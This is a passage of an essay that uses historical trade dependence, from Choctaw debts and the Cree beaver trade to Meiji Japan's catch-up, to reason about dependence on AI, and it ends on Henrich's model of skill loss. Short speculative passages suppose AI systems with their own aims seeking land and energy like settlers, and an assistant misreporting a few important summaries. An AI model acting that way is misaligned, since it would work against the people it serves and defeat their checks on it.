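Individuals had run up the debts, but the Choctaws held their land in common, so those who had never owed a trader anything lost it too. The neighbouring Chickasaws had lost land the same way a few months earlier. Chickasaw.tv's *A deal struck with the federal government* relates that two of their leaders told the Americans they had no land to sell. An American agent then produced evidence of more than $20,000 in debts to trading companies, and the United States paid off $20,000 in return for 2.25 million acres, or less than a cent an acre. Chickasaw leaders still had some room to bargain, and David Nichols (2017) argues in *Dispossession and Integration* that they often struck shrewd deals in this period, winning commercial rights on the roads the government built through their territory.

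### How dependent were the Choctaws?

White also relied on what the Choctaws said about themselves. In 1772 a chief named Appapaye told the British that his people were "poor Ignorant Red men" who depended on their father the king, and White took such speeches as a sign that Choctaw resistance had broken. Van Hoak disagrees. He found the same language in Choctaw speeches to the French from decades earlier, and he thinks it was a way of asking for presents. In a Choctaw family the mother's brother was in charge of the children, while the father had no authority over them and owed them kindness. A chief who called the king his father was telling him to be generous, without promising to obey.

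Van Hoak's *Untangling the Roots of Dependency* (1999) argued that the Choctaws adapted well enough to keep some economic independence before and after the Americans forced them west. It also argued that White exaggerated the damage from liquor and ignored the Choctaws' own efforts to stop the liquor trade.

The argument about speeches is convincing, and it is a reason to be careful about inferring dependence from what a people says when it wants something. But it doesn't explain the missing deer or the debts, which the 1805 treaty confirms. Van Hoak also accepts that the Choctaws lost their leverage. Spain and the United States settled their boundary dispute in 1795, Spanish influence faded soon afterwards, and the Choctaws then had nobody else to turn to. He and White disagree much more about how poor the Choctaws were than about how weak their position had become.

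Debt explains less about the worst thing that happened to the Choctaws, the loss of their remaining land in Mississippi. O'Brien attributes this mainly to American population growth, racism, and demand for cotton land, which had soared after the cotton gin spread in the 1790s. By then the Choctaws had done much to become less dependent on deerskins. They raised livestock, grew cotton, sold food and baskets, and invited missionaries to teach English and arithmetic. Some of the richer families also held enslaved people. Even so, Mississippi extended its laws over their territory in January 1830, and in September, after Congress had passed the Indian Removal Act, they signed a treaty exchanging their land for territory in the west.

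O'Brien may be right that the chiefs' success in the American economy made them more dependent on the United States and left them with fewer options. Dependence made the purchase of 1805 cheaper and quieter than a war, but it was probably not necessary for the removal of 1830. Even without debt, the Choctaws would still have held good cotton land beside a far larger population that wanted it, and Jefferson wrote in the same letter that the Americans had "only to shut our hand to crush them".

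### Nations that kept their suppliers competing

*Thundersticks* (2016), David Silverman's history of firearms in Native North America, describes how several nations rose to power between the early seventeenth and late nineteenth centuries with guns they could not make, among them the Iroquois, the Comanches and the Blackfeet. His findings suggest that dependence on foreign weapons was not enough to ruin a people, since the most heavily armed nations were generally not the first to fall. Vanessa Holden's *Firearms and the Violent Transformation of Native America* (2016) presents his argument.

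Native peoples kept their independence by having several suppliers. A nation might buy from the English, the French and the Dutch, from rival English colonies, or from other Native peoples who acted as middlemen. Leaders warned traders that they would buy elsewhere unless they got powder, shot and gun repairs on good terms, and they threatened traders who also armed their enemies. Colonial governments often could not cut off the supply even in wartime, because some colonists kept selling to the enemy at the risk of execution. Silverman (2018) notes in *Shot through with Contradictions* that in the Second Seminole War (1835–42), the Seminoles' several foreign sources helped them fight on far longer than most Americans expected and win important concessions.

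Silverman concludes that "gun dependency was not a Trojan horse for colonialism". Most nations were still well armed when they lost their independence, so a shortage of weapons can't explain their defeat. He also claims that needing foreign technology never made Native peoples politically or economically dependent on colonial states. This is too strong for the Choctaws after 1800, who had lost their choice of suppliers and were paying their debts with land. His evidence does support the narrower claim that Native peoples could need foreign goods and stay politically independent as long as rival powers competed to supply them.

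Guns also did great harm to peoples without them, who risked captivity, enslavement and the loss of their hunting grounds to armed neighbours. Refusing to buy guns was hardly an option, which makes this an unusually violent case of the premise about competition. Silverman stresses that armed nations nearly always rose at the expense of other Native peoples. The trade left latecomers weak relative to everyone else, though it made few of its early customers weak relative to Europeans.

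### Cree traders and the beaver

The Cree and their neighbours, who sold furs to the Hudson's Bay Company in what is now Canada, are a better case for judging the effects of trade alone, because few settlers came to that cold country in the eighteenth century. *The Indian and the Fur Trade*, a survey in the journal Manitoba History, points out that older historians tended to assume European goods were irresistibly superior and so made their buyers dependent.

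In *Trade, Consumption, and the Native Economy* (2001), the economists Ann Carlos and Frank Lewis examined how Native traders behaved, using the accounts of York Factory, a Hudson's Bay Company post on Hudson Bay. Between 1716 and 1770, as the price of furs rose, the traders put more effort into the fur trade and bought more goods. They also spent a growing share on tobacco, alcohol and other luxuries, and a smaller share on tools and household goods. People desperate for necessities would probably not spend extra income this way. This suggests that most of the traders could have bought much less without going hungry, although the accounts can't show how they would have managed without gunpowder.

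The company sold them sixty to seventy kinds of goods, according to the history journal Commonplace's review of a later book by the two economists. It had an official price list, but posts near French traders had to offer competitive prices, which their managers then had to justify to London. Elsewhere the company had more power. It paid in goods instead of cash until the late nineteenth century, so people had to sell their furs at the same post where they wanted to buy, according to eCampusOntario's textbook chapter *Economies prior to the late 20th Century*.

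The danger to the Cree came from the animals. The average price of a beaver pelt in London rose from about 5 shillings in 1713 to more than 16 in 1763, and hunters responded by trapping more. To estimate the effect, Carlos and Lewis used a standard formula for how fast an animal population grows:

*F*(*X*) = *aX* − *bX*²

*X* is the number of beavers, *a* is their fastest possible growth rate, and *b* is *a* divided by the largest population the land can support. Suppose a region can support 100,000 beavers and *a* is 0.3. With 50,000 beavers, the population grows by 7,500 a year, which is the most that hunters can take every year without shrinking the population. With 25,000, it grows by only 5,625, so hunters who still take 7,500 shrink it further each year.

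Carlos and Lewis estimate that this is roughly what happened. Beaver numbers were near the level that sustains the largest yearly catch until the 1730s, then fell to about half that level, like the drop from 50,000 to 25,000 in the example. York Factory took in an average of 34,300 pelts a year in 1740–43 but 15,500 in the 1760s. At Fort Albany, another company post, the number fell from about 19,000 a year in the first two decades of the century to 3,600 in 1770. Nobody counted live beavers, and some of the missing pelts may have gone to French or Montreal traders instead, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

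Competition among buyers thus raised the price of the Cree's furs, and the higher price encouraged the Cree to use up the animals that made them worth trading with. In 1821 the Hudson's Bay Company merged with its main rival, and it was the only large buyer in the region until the late 1840s. Silk also replaced beaver in fashionable men's hats during the nineteenth century, which the Cree could do nothing about.

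### Muskets, steel axes and cotton cloth

The Māori of New Zealand bought muskets in large numbers after 1815, mostly with flax, timber and food. Hongi Hika, a northern leader, visited England in 1820 and came home the following year with several hundred muskets. As in North America, the groups that bought guns first attacked rivals that had none, and the survivors moved to flax swamps or worked day and night to buy their own. By the time most tribes were armed and the fighting died down in the 1830s, perhaps 20,000 people had been killed, though estimates vary widely.

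In 1840, when Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed the Treaty of Waitangi, about 2,000 Europeans lived among perhaps 80,000 Māori. The British needed Māori consent, or at least restraint. Less than twenty years later, settlers slightly outnumbered Māori, whose population was falling, largely because of disease. In the 1860s the colonial government fought several tribes and confiscated about 3 million acres. Māori fighters were still formidable, but settlers no longer relied on Māori for food or safety. An online essay, *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, argues that muskets, fortifications and leaders who could negotiate won the Māori better treatment than Aboriginal Australians received. Its writer is not a historian and admits to having read only a little on the subject. The essay also points out that Britain colonised New Zealand about fifty years after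 Australia, when a humanitarian movement had made colonial violence embarrassing, so weapons may explain only part of the difference.

Steel axes harmed the Yir Yoront of northern Australia, with conquest playing little part. The anthropologist Lauriston Sharp, who lived with them in the 1930s, described this in *Steel Axes for Stone-Age Australians* (1952). Only men had made and owned stone axes, so women, who did much of the chopping, had to ask a man for his. The stone came through a chain of trading partners from quarries about 400 miles to the south. From about 1915, missionaries gave out steel axes, including to women and young men. Older men kept away from the mission and ended up borrowing axes from their juniors. The trading partnerships and the yearly gatherings where partners met lost much of their purpose.

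Steel axes saved the Yir Yoront some time, which Sharp thought they mostly spent asleep. But they lost social ties and ranks that had depended on axes being hard to get. Not everyone would call this a harm, since a woman who no longer had to beg for an axe had gained something. Sharp arrived nearly twenty years after the first large gifts of axes, so he had to reconstruct the earlier way of life, and he could not fully separate the effects of the axes from those of the mission. Still, this case is the closest of these to what Carvalho fears, because the skill of making axes lost its value and the relationships built on it weakened.

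India's textile workers were originally the stronger party, selling cotton cloth all over the world. By common estimates, India made about a quarter of the world's manufactured goods in 1750 but only about 2 percent in 1900. Some of that drop reflects faster industrial growth elsewhere, but many spinners and weavers also lost their work. David Clingingsmith and Jeffrey Williamson, in *Deindustrialization in 18th and 19th Century India* (2008), distinguish two stages. In the later eighteenth century, the break-up of the Mughal empire and a series of droughts made grain more expensive. Weavers needed higher wages to eat, which made their cloth less competitive before British factories were much of a threat. From about 1810, cheap factory-made yarn and cloth caused most of the decline.

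Other historians give more weight to colonial policy. Britain had long kept out Indian cloth with bans and heavy duties, while India under British rule let in British cloth almost freely. Tirthankar Roy has argued that the decline was narrower than it sounds, because factory yarn ruined hand-spinning but many hand-weavers survived by using the cheaper yarn themselves. From the 1850s, Indian businessmen also built cotton mills in Bombay. The spinners' loss was mostly permanent, but India could still make cloth.

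### What the bargaining power rested on

In each case, people could bargain only while outsiders needed something from them.

| People | What they needed | What outsiders needed from them | Why that need shrank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choctaws | Guns, powder, cloth | Military allies, deerskins | Rival empires withdrew and deer became scarce |
| Cree and neighbours | Tools, guns, tobacco | Beaver pelts | Buyers merged, beavers dwindled and fashions changed |
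| Māori | Muskets, powder | Food, flax, restraint | Settlers became more numerous |
| Yir Yoront | Steel axes | Very little | They had little to sell from the start |
| Indian spinners | Customers | Cotton yarn | Factories made it more cheaply |

The Choctaws lost their position even though they had dealt skilfully with both France and Spain. Hunters were partly responsible for the overhunting, but most of the changes that weakened the Choctaws happened far away. France gave up its colonies because it lost a war with Britain, and Spain settled its border with the United States for its own reasons.

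Dependence on trade could also benefit a people for generations before it harmed them. In *On Historical Thinking; Thinking about Technology*, Adam Sowards writes that the peoples of the Great Plains chose to adopt guns and horses, which brought them wealth and military strength for a century or more. But they then needed ammunition from traders and grass for their herds, and those who gave up some of their farming to hunt bison had less to fall back on. Sowards wrote with AI in mind, though he warns against treating the past as an exact match. If dependence can take a hundred years to become dangerous, a decade or two of benefits from AI would be only weak evidence that depending on it is safe.

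### AI as a tool, a rival, or a rival's tool

The stronger trading partners had their own aims. The Hudson's Bay Company wanted furs, and the United States wanted land. AI might have no aims of its own, in which case the comparison depends on who controls it.

If people own the AI they rely on and can repair or replace it, they are better placed than any of these peoples, because they don't depend on a trading partner for it. The Choctaws would have been in this position if they had made their own gunpowder. They would still have faced settlers, but no creditor could have used debts for gunpowder to obtain their land.

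The resemblance is closest if AI is a tool that someone else controls. Carvalho imagines a few American companies supplying most of the world's artificial labour, and the United States using this to launch what amount to labour strikes against other countries. Countries that can't build advanced AI would have little to bargain with except resources such as rare minerals, much as the Cree had beaver. Jefferson's trading houses sold good products at honest prices, but the danger lay in the seller's long-term aims and in the disappearance of other sellers. A government that is offered excellent AI for less than any competitor charges should therefore ask why the price is so low.

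Having several suppliers would help, as it helped the nations in Silverman's history. Carvalho thought this more likely after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model that anyone could download. If a country has its own copy of a model, the developer can't take it away. But the country would still need chips and electricity to run it, just as a gun needs powder. It would also need newer models if its rivals had them.

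AI systems that had their own aims and that no one controlled would be more like settlers than traders. They might want land and energy, as Moravec feared. If so, people's skills would give them about as little protection as cotton farming gave the Choctaws in 1830, when the United States took their land. People could try to play such systems off against one another, but rivals can also make peace without consulting those who depend on their rivalry, as Spain and the United States did in 1795.

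Some of the differences are encouraging. Epidemics killed a large part of many indigenous populations just when they most needed to organise, and buying AI does not do that. People also design AI and can try to shape its aims, whereas the Choctaws had no say in what Jefferson wanted. Other differences are worrying. Europeans who wanted furs depended on Native trappers' skill and knowledge of the country, which gave the trappers a strong position for generations. Developers are building AI to do the work that gives people their bargaining power, so people could lose it much sooner.

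## States that fell behind, and states that caught up

China, Japan and the Ottoman Empire also faced stronger industrial powers in the nineteenth century. Unlike the Choctaws or the Māori, they kept their own governments, so their rulers had some choice about how to respond. Japan eventually caught up with the countries that had overtaken it, so falling behind need not be permanent, at least between countries. Whether this is reassuring about AI depends on what allowed Japan to catch up.

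### China and the Opium Wars

For centuries China was at least as rich as Europe. Broadberry, Guan and Li (2021), in *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence*, estimated Chinese output per person back to 980. They worked backwards from a detailed estimate for 1840, using records of farmland, crop yields, industry and government. The table compares their revised figures with the British estimates they used in an earlier version of the study. All are in 1990 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries.

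| Year | China | Britain | China as a share of Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1090 | 820 | 750 | 109% |
| 1500 | 790 | 1,110 | 71% |
| 1700 | 1,030 | 1,560 | 66% |
| 1750 | 730 | 1,710 | 43% |
| 1800 | 650 | 2,080 | 31% |
| 1840 | 600 | 2,520 | 24% |

China fell behind and also grew poorer. Between 1700 and 1840 its total output rose by about three quarters, but its population tripled, so output per person fell by about 40 percent. Output per person was unusually high in 1700 because the wars that brought the Qing dynasty to power had killed many people and left the survivors with more land each.

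The national average also hides large differences between regions. Broadberry and Zhai (2025), in *Innovation and the Great Divergence*, found that the Yangzi Delta, China's richest region, stayed roughly level with Britain and the Netherlands until about 1700. All these estimates are rough. The economist Peter Solar pointed out that the earlier version of the study implausibly put the government's share of the economy under the Ming dynasty as high as 35 percent. Correcting this lowered the Ming figures by about 14 percent on average but didn't change the date at which China and Europe diverged.

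Dependence can't explain this divergence. According to Broadberry and colleagues, imports and exports together were less than 1 percent of Chinese output before 1800. In 1793 the Qianlong emperor told George III, more or less correctly, that China had no need of British manufactures.

The gap became dangerous when Britain used force against China. In 1839 a Qing official, Lin Zexu, confiscated and destroyed more than 20,000 chests of opium that foreign merchants, mostly British, had brought to China illegally. Britain sent a fleet and won the war that followed. China gave up Hong Kong and opened five ports to foreign trade under the Treaty of Nanjing (1842). It lost a second war, against Britain and France, in 1860. The treaties held Chinese tariffs to about 5 percent and exempted many foreigners from Chinese courts.

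From the early 1860s, a group of Chinese officials tried to obtain Western weapons and machines without greatly changing how the country was governed. Historians call their programme the Self-Strengthening Movement. Its leaders built an arsenal in Shanghai and, with French engineers, a shipyard in Fuzhou. They also founded a steamship company and sent 120 boys to study in the United States. By the mid-1880s China had two German-built battleships more powerful than anything in the Japanese navy.

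The programme lacked money and steady support from the central government. Provincial officials ran most of the projects and competed for funds. When the French attacked the Fuzhou fleet in 1884, the northern fleet gave it almost no help. The court called the students home in 1881, before most had finished their degrees. Ambitious young men still studied the Confucian classics, because the examinations for government office tested little else until 1905. In 1895 Japan defeated China, took Taiwan and demanded a payment worth more than two years of the Qing government's revenue.

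The defeat may make the movement look worse than it was. The historian Benjamin Elman argues that the arsenals and shipyards were impressive for their time, and that people regarded them as failures only after 1895. From 1850 to 1864, the Qing government had also fought the Taiping rebellion, in which 20 million or more people died. It is hard to say how the government would have done without that war.

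### What Japan imported

Japan had no great head start. Its output per person in 1850 was about a quarter of Britain's, and Broadberry and Zhai found that it overtook the Yangzi Delta's only after 1868. American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, and it had to sign treaties much like China's, which kept tariffs low and allowed foreign courts.

In 1868 a group of samurai overthrew the shogun's government in the name of the Meiji emperor. Within five years the new rulers had abolished the feudal domains and introduced a national land tax payable in money, which gave them a single budget. Several of the most senior ministers spent well over a year touring America and Europe to see what was worth copying.

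They also hired foreigners. In the mid-1870s the government employed about 500 of them, and paid some more than its own ministers. Henry Dyer, a Scottish engineer, was 24 when he arrived to run a new engineering college. The government meant to replace these foreigners as soon as it could. British engineers directed the building of the country's first railway, which opened in 1872, but by 1880 Japanese engineers had dug a railway tunnel through the hills near Kyoto without them. Japan depended on foreigners for technology only temporarily, because it paid them to teach as well as to build.

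Industry took longer. In 1883, fifteen years after the revolution, raw materials and other unprocessed goods still made up 80 percent of Japan's exports. Over the next thirteen years, the share of manufactured goods tripled to around 60 percent. In *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) attribute this change to technical books. They searched library catalogues in 33 languages and found that in 1870, 84 percent of all technical books were in English, French, German or Italian, while only 71 books were in Arabic. By 1890, Japanese had more technical books than any language except English and French.

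Translators were stuck at first because Japanese had no words for much of what they were describing. The government produced a large technical dictionary and paid for translations. Of the translators whose employers Juhász and colleagues could trace, 74 percent worked for the government. *Translating Technology in Japan's Meiji Enlightenment, 1870–1879* describes how private translators also published their own books on Western technology, helped by cheap printing.

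To test whether the books mattered, Juhász and colleagues compared the wording of each industry's technical manuals with that of British patents from 1780 to 1852. Textile manuals shared much of their wording with the patents and charcoal manuals shared little, so textile makers presumably had more to learn from Britain. Japanese industries that scored one standard deviation higher on this measure tended to have exports that grew 12 percentage points faster a year and productivity that grew 1.2 points faster. The pattern appeared in Japan only once the books were available, and on average it did not appear in countries whose languages had few of them.

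This is good evidence that written instructions helped, but weaker evidence that they were decisive. In the 1880s, Japanese businessmen also began importing whole cotton mills, and the first engineering graduates were gaining experience. Both changes would have favoured the same industries.

By 1910 Japan's cotton-spinning mills produced 96 percent as much per unit of capital as Britain's, and its weaving mills produced 98 percent as much. The figures for Chinese mills were 79 and 66 percent. But by Angus Maddison's widely used estimates, Japan's output per person was still less than a third of Britain's in 1913 and reached the British level only in the 1970s. Cotton, Japan's best industry, thus took about forty years to catch up with Britain's, and the Japanese economy as a whole took a century.

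The Ottoman Empire reformed earlier than Japan but still clearly fell behind western Europe. Most specialists, however, have abandoned the "decline thesis", the older view that the empire was in steady, absolute decline from the death of Sultan Suleiman in 1566 until its end after the First World War. That view relied too much on Ottoman officials who complained, often after losing influence themselves, that everything had been better in Suleiman's day. It also could not explain how the empire lasted another three and a half centuries. The Ottomans were still winning wars against European powers in the 1730s. In the nineteenth century they reorganised their army, law and schools, but they did so between frequent wars, while a treaty of 1838 with Britain kept their tariffs low. They began borrowing abroad in 1854 and defaulted in the 1870s, and from 1881 an agency run for their mostly European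 creditors collected several of their taxes.

### Whether falling behind lasts

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued in the 1950s that countries that industrialize late have an advantage, because they can borrow techniques that others spent generations inventing. The further behind a country is, the more it can borrow and the faster it can grow once it starts. But it may lack the private investors and skilled managers who built industry in Britain, so banks or the state have to stand in for them. Japan fits this description well. However, most of the countries that were poor in 1870 did not catch up, so having techniques to borrow is not enough on its own.

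Comin, Easterly and Gong (2010), in *Was the Wealth of Nations determined in 1000 BC?*, suggest that latecomers usually stay behind. For the places that make up today's countries, they recorded which technologies people used in 1000 BC, AD 0 and 1500, such as paper, the magnetic compass, firearms and steel for 1500. They then gave each place a score for each date. The scores for 1500 predicted how rich countries are now, and the older scores predicted the later ones. They argue that this is because people can adopt a new technology more easily when they already have related ones. For example, a society with good blacksmiths will find it easier to make guns.

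*Ancestry and Long-Run Growth Reading Club*, a blog discussion of the paper, points out that early technology is only mildly predictive if one scores the place, but highly predictive if one scores the ancestors of the people who live there now. The United States, for example, scores low for the people who lived there in 1500 and high for the ancestors of most present-day Americans. Migrants may have brought skills with them, but they also brought weapons and the habit of taking other people's land. Neighbouring countries also resemble one another in many ways, so there are fewer independent cases than countries. China scored nearly as high as western Europe in 1500, so the scores could not have predicted the divergence that followed.

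Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) summarises work by Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, who followed 25 technologies in 139 countries over about two centuries. They separated when a technology arrives from how much people end up using it. Suppose one country gets telephones ten years late but eventually has as many as the leader, relative to its income. Its curve of telephone use has the same shape as the leader's but starts ten years later. If another country gets telephones on time but levels off at a fifth as many, its curve starts when the leader's does but stays lower.

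Comin and Mestieri found that poor countries now adopt new technologies with less delay than they used to. They got the internet only about six years after rich countries. But the gap in how intensively rich and poor countries use a technology has widened, and Comin and Mestieri think this accounts for much of the growing difference in incomes.

Their method assumes that every technology spreads along a similarly shaped curve in every country, which lets them estimate a starting date even where early records are missing. If the shape differs, they may mistake a slow start for a late one. It is also hard to tell cause from effect, because people who are poor for other reasons buy fewer telephones. Still, the distinction between when a technology arrives and how much people use it is useful for AI. A country where everyone has a chatbot on their phone may have adopted AI with almost no delay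 but still do hardly any of its work with it.

These cases and statistics suggest four conditions for catching up:

- People in the country that is behind must be able to do what people in the leading country do, once they have the same training and equipment.
- They must be able to copy the leader's techniques.
- They need time, which means the leader can't be moving away too fast.
- Their government must be free to act and able to pay for what it decides.

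Japan met all four conditions, though its treaties restricted it until 1899 and restricted its tariffs until 1911. China met the condition about ability as fully as Japan did, as its growth since the 1980s has shown, but in the nineteenth century it mainly lacked a government that could act.

### Countries that buy AI from abroad

People in poor countries are as able as anyone else, but their ability may stop helping those countries catch up. For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones. Trammell and Patel explain that poor countries had plenty of workers who could produce far more with modern equipment, so importing it paid off quickly. If machines could do all the work, a new machine would produce no more in a country full of underemployed people than anywhere else. If one country then had 100 units of capital per person and another had 10, and both earned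 the same return and reinvested the same share of it, the first would still be ten times richer in a century.

This conclusion depends on full automation. If AI does only office work, poor countries could specialise in physical work, as Coefficient Giving accepts. United Nations University's *Algorithm Divide* argues that the old route to growth through labour and manufacturing is already collapsing, but that claim seems premature while most factories still need workers.

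Copying has become easier in one respect. A country needed years to learn how to run a cotton mill, but anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight AI model, one whose developer has published the numbers that make up the trained system. Epoch AI, the research organisation that published Barnett's wage forecasts, estimated in late 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using a broader index of test scores, it put the average gap at about three months. Both estimates are at least a year old and are based on test results, and a model can do well on tests without being equally useful at work.

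*An Open Door*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, treats open models as a way for developing countries to adapt AI to their own needs instead of depending on foreign companies. But a country doesn't learn how to make the next model by downloading the current one. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, a 2026 essay in the magazine Asterisk, Anton Leicht also doubts that open models will stay as close to the best models as they are now. Training and running the best models takes more and more computing power, which those who are behind can't afford, and he thinks Chinese companies are starting to keep their best models to themselves.

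Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, estimated what would happen if poor countries put AI to productive use ten years later than rich ones. The delay comes mainly from costs. In its example, a robot costs $50,000 a year to run and replaces a worker who earns $65,000 in Seattle or $2,000 in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi. The robot already saves money in Seattle. To match the worker's wage in Lilongwe, its yearly cost would have to fall to $2,000, which takes about 14 years if the cost halves every three years. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) showed that under these assumptions poor countries follow the same path as rich ones, a fixed number of years behind.

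The same delay does much more harm when the leader is growing fast:

| Growth of the leading economy | Leader's advantage with a two-month delay | With a ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 0.3% | 22% |
| 18% a year | 3% | 420% |

The 18 percent is the growth rate that Coefficient Giving assumes under full automation. If growth takes 15 years to reach that rate, it calculates that average income in poorer countries after 25 years would be about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. Most economists expect AI to add far less to growth, and under their forecasts the gap would be modest. People in Lilongwe would also be better off than they are now. If low wages are what delays automation there, they would keep their jobs and some leverage for longer than people in Seattle.

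The freedom to act changed most visibly in 2026. Leicht reports that in April Anthropic gave a small group of American organisations access to its Claude Mythos model, and none abroad. When the company wanted to give more organisations access, the US government objected, citing security and a shortage of computing power. By late May, a handful of American firms had been the only users of the most capable model for two months. A later executive order gave the government exclusive access to new frontier models for up to 30 days before their release. The administration also used export controls in a dispute with Anthropic over cybersecurity, and these controls in effect cut off foreign users of another model, Claude Fable 5.

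As the table shows, a two-month delay reduces ordinary growth very little. Leicht replies that some uses of AI are contests. A bank that defends itself with last month's model against an attacker using this month's may lose, as even a well-built fleet of sailing ships would lose to steamships. That seems right for cyberattacks and some kinds of trading, but much less so for hospitals or farms.

Leicht thinks middle powers, countries with advanced economies but no leading AI company, will be tempted to protect their own AI industries, which can't compete because they lack money, talent and chips. Their other firms would then have to use worse AI and would need protection too. These countries might keep growing at today's pace and live quite well, but they would have less and less that the leading countries wanted to buy and hardly any say in world affairs. South Korea and Taiwan succeeded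 after protecting their industries, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world, which made it easier to rejoin the world economy. Rejoining gets harder each year for a country that grows more slowly.

He recommends that countries accept technological dependence on American AI, bargain over the terms, and make the dependence mutual. Countries could offer sites and electricity for data centres in exchange for guaranteed access. They could also specialise in things that AI companies can't do without, as the Netherlands does with the machines that print advanced chips.

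This is sensible up to a point, since a supplier that needs its customer is less likely to cut it off. But Leicht's own account of 2026 is a reason for caution. If Washington could stop foreign access to a model because of a quarrel with an American company, a customer might lose access without having done anything wrong. Leicht thinks the United States is unlikely to break an agreement if that means giving up data centres it has already paid for. That is probably true in quiet times, but if the United States did break the agreement, the host country would have data centres and no model to run in them.

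Japan in the 1870s bought the best foreign help it could get while training its own people to do without it. A middle power could similarly pay for American models while keeping engineers who can run and modify open models on computers at home. In an emergency it would have to accept a worse model, but having that fallback would strengthen its bargaining position. It would also be paying for a backup it may never use.

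### Whether people could catch up with AI

If AI surpassed people at everything, humanity as a whole would be behind. The condition for catching up that Japan met most easily was that its engineers could learn to do everything British engineers did, and so could replace them. People could not replace AI this way unless they became more capable themselves. The main proposals for achieving this are to connect brains to computers, to run copies of brains on computers, and to work through AI assistants.

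Brain-computer interfaces read signals from the brain, usually through implanted electrodes, and turn them into commands or words. In 2026 they are still mostly experimental devices for people with paralysis. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, had about twenty trial participants at the start of the year. In 2024 researchers at the University of California, Davis reported that a man whose speech was barely intelligible because of motor neurone disease could talk through a computer at about 32 words a minute, with about 97 percent of the words correct. This restored much of what he had lost, but it was still much slower than normal speech, which is around 150 words a minute.

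A faster connection might not help healthy people much. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated that people think and act at only about 10 bits a second. A typist who copies 120 words a minute presses about ten keys a second, and each letter carries about one bit of information because the letters before it make it easy to guess. The eyes take in vastly more. If the estimate is roughly right, the limit is thinking, not the connection. An implant could get around that limit only by doing some of the thinking itself, which would make it an AI assistant inside the user's head.

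Whole brain emulation would mean scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. The copy could run faster than a living brain, and there could be thousands of copies. Researchers are a long way from this. In 2024 a large collaboration published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, or 600,000 times as many. A simulation would also need to include how strong each connection is and how it changes. Biologists have known nearly all the wiring of a small roundworm's 302 neurons since 1986, but by 2025 nobody had a simulation that reproduced everything the worm does.

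Even a perfect emulation of a human brain might not keep up with AI. An emulated accountant would need enough computing power to run a whole brain. If an AI system could do the same job with a thousandth of that power, the emulation would cost a thousand times as much to run. Emulations could redesign themselves to be more efficient, but after enough changes it would be doubtful whether they were still people who had caught up or a new kind of AI that started from people. Everyone who stayed in a living body would be as far behind as before.

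Working through AI assistants is the only one of these options that large numbers of people already use. An assistant can explain a new technique, summarise a field and write the program a user has in mind, helping her do things she could not have done alone. Chess suggests how long such partnerships may last. In 2005 two American amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had computers, because the amateurs used their machines better. Chess programs have since improved so much that a human partner adds almost nothing. But chess is an easy case for machines, since its rules and goal are fixed. People should remain useful for longer in work where someone has to decide the goal.

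The assistant may also increase the dependence it is meant to reduce. Suppose a scientist can read 200 papers a year in a field that publishes 1,000, and she starts using an assistant to summarise the rest. Other scientists do the same and write more, so the number of papers published each year grows by 40 percent annually. After ten years it reaches about 29,000. She can still read 200 of them carefully, but that is now less than 1 percent of the field instead of 20 percent. She has lost no skill and is better informed than ever, but she now needs the assistant to do a job she could easily have done without it at the start.

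She can still check the assistant without reading everything. If she reads 200 randomly chosen papers each year and finds that every summary is accurate, she can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1.5 percent of all the summaries are wrong. This holds whether there are 1,000 papers or a million. The check would catch a careless assistant but could easily miss one that misreported only a few important papers. It also works only as long as she can understand the papers, so she has to keep up the skill of reading them even when her daily work no longer requires it.

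## How societies lose techniques they once had

A scientist can maintain her skill at reading papers by practising it, but her field keeps the skill only if newcomers learn it from people like her. They may fail to learn it even if everyone tries. Anthropologists have studied this kind of loss mostly in small societies without writing, where people had to learn a craft from someone who already practised it.

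### Copying the best net-maker

The best-known explanation is a mathematical model by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). In a group that makes fishing nets, for example, each new generation tries to copy the best net-maker. Most learners end up worse than she is, because they can see what she does but have to guess why, and they forget some of it. A few end up better, through a lucky mistake or a successful experiment. The next generation then copies the best of them.

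Henrich's formula for the change in average skill from one generation to the next, Δ*z*, is

Δ*z* = −*α* + *β*(*ε* + ln *N*)

*N* is the number of people who learn from the same best practitioner. *α* is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, so it is large for skills that are hard to pick up by watching. *β* is how much the copies differ from one another. *ε* is a mathematical constant, about 0.577, and ln is the natural logarithm. Both come from the curve Henrich uses for the quality of copies, on which most cluster at a distance *α* below the original but a few are much better.

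Suppose *α* is 7 and *β* is 1. The most common result is then a copy 7 points worse than the original, but a few very good copies reduce the average loss to 7 − 0.577, or about 6.42 points. On this curve, the best of *N* people is on average *β* ln *N* points better than the average person, which here is ln *N*. Each generation therefore gains ln *N* points by copying the best person instead of an average one, and loses about 6.42 points by copying imperfectly. The gain equals the loss when *N* is about 616. The nets get better over time with more learners than that and worse with fewer.

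The same reasoning gives the smallest group that can sustain any skill:

*N*\* = *e*^(*α*/*β* − *ε*)

The ratio *α*/*β* measures how difficult the skill is to pass on. In the table, *β* is 1.

| Difficulty (*α*/*β*) | Learners needed | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 800 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 227 | +2.87 | +1.26 |
| 7 | 616 | +1.87 | +0.26 |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.87 | −0.74 |
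| 9 | 4,550 | −0.13 | −1.74 |

Each extra point of difficulty multiplies the number of learners needed by about 2.7. If a group shrinks from 4,000 learners to 800, its members will go on improving at the easier crafts while they lose one of difficulty 8. (Henrich describes 4,000 people as slowly improving even at a skill of difficulty 9, but his formula puts them just below the threshold.)

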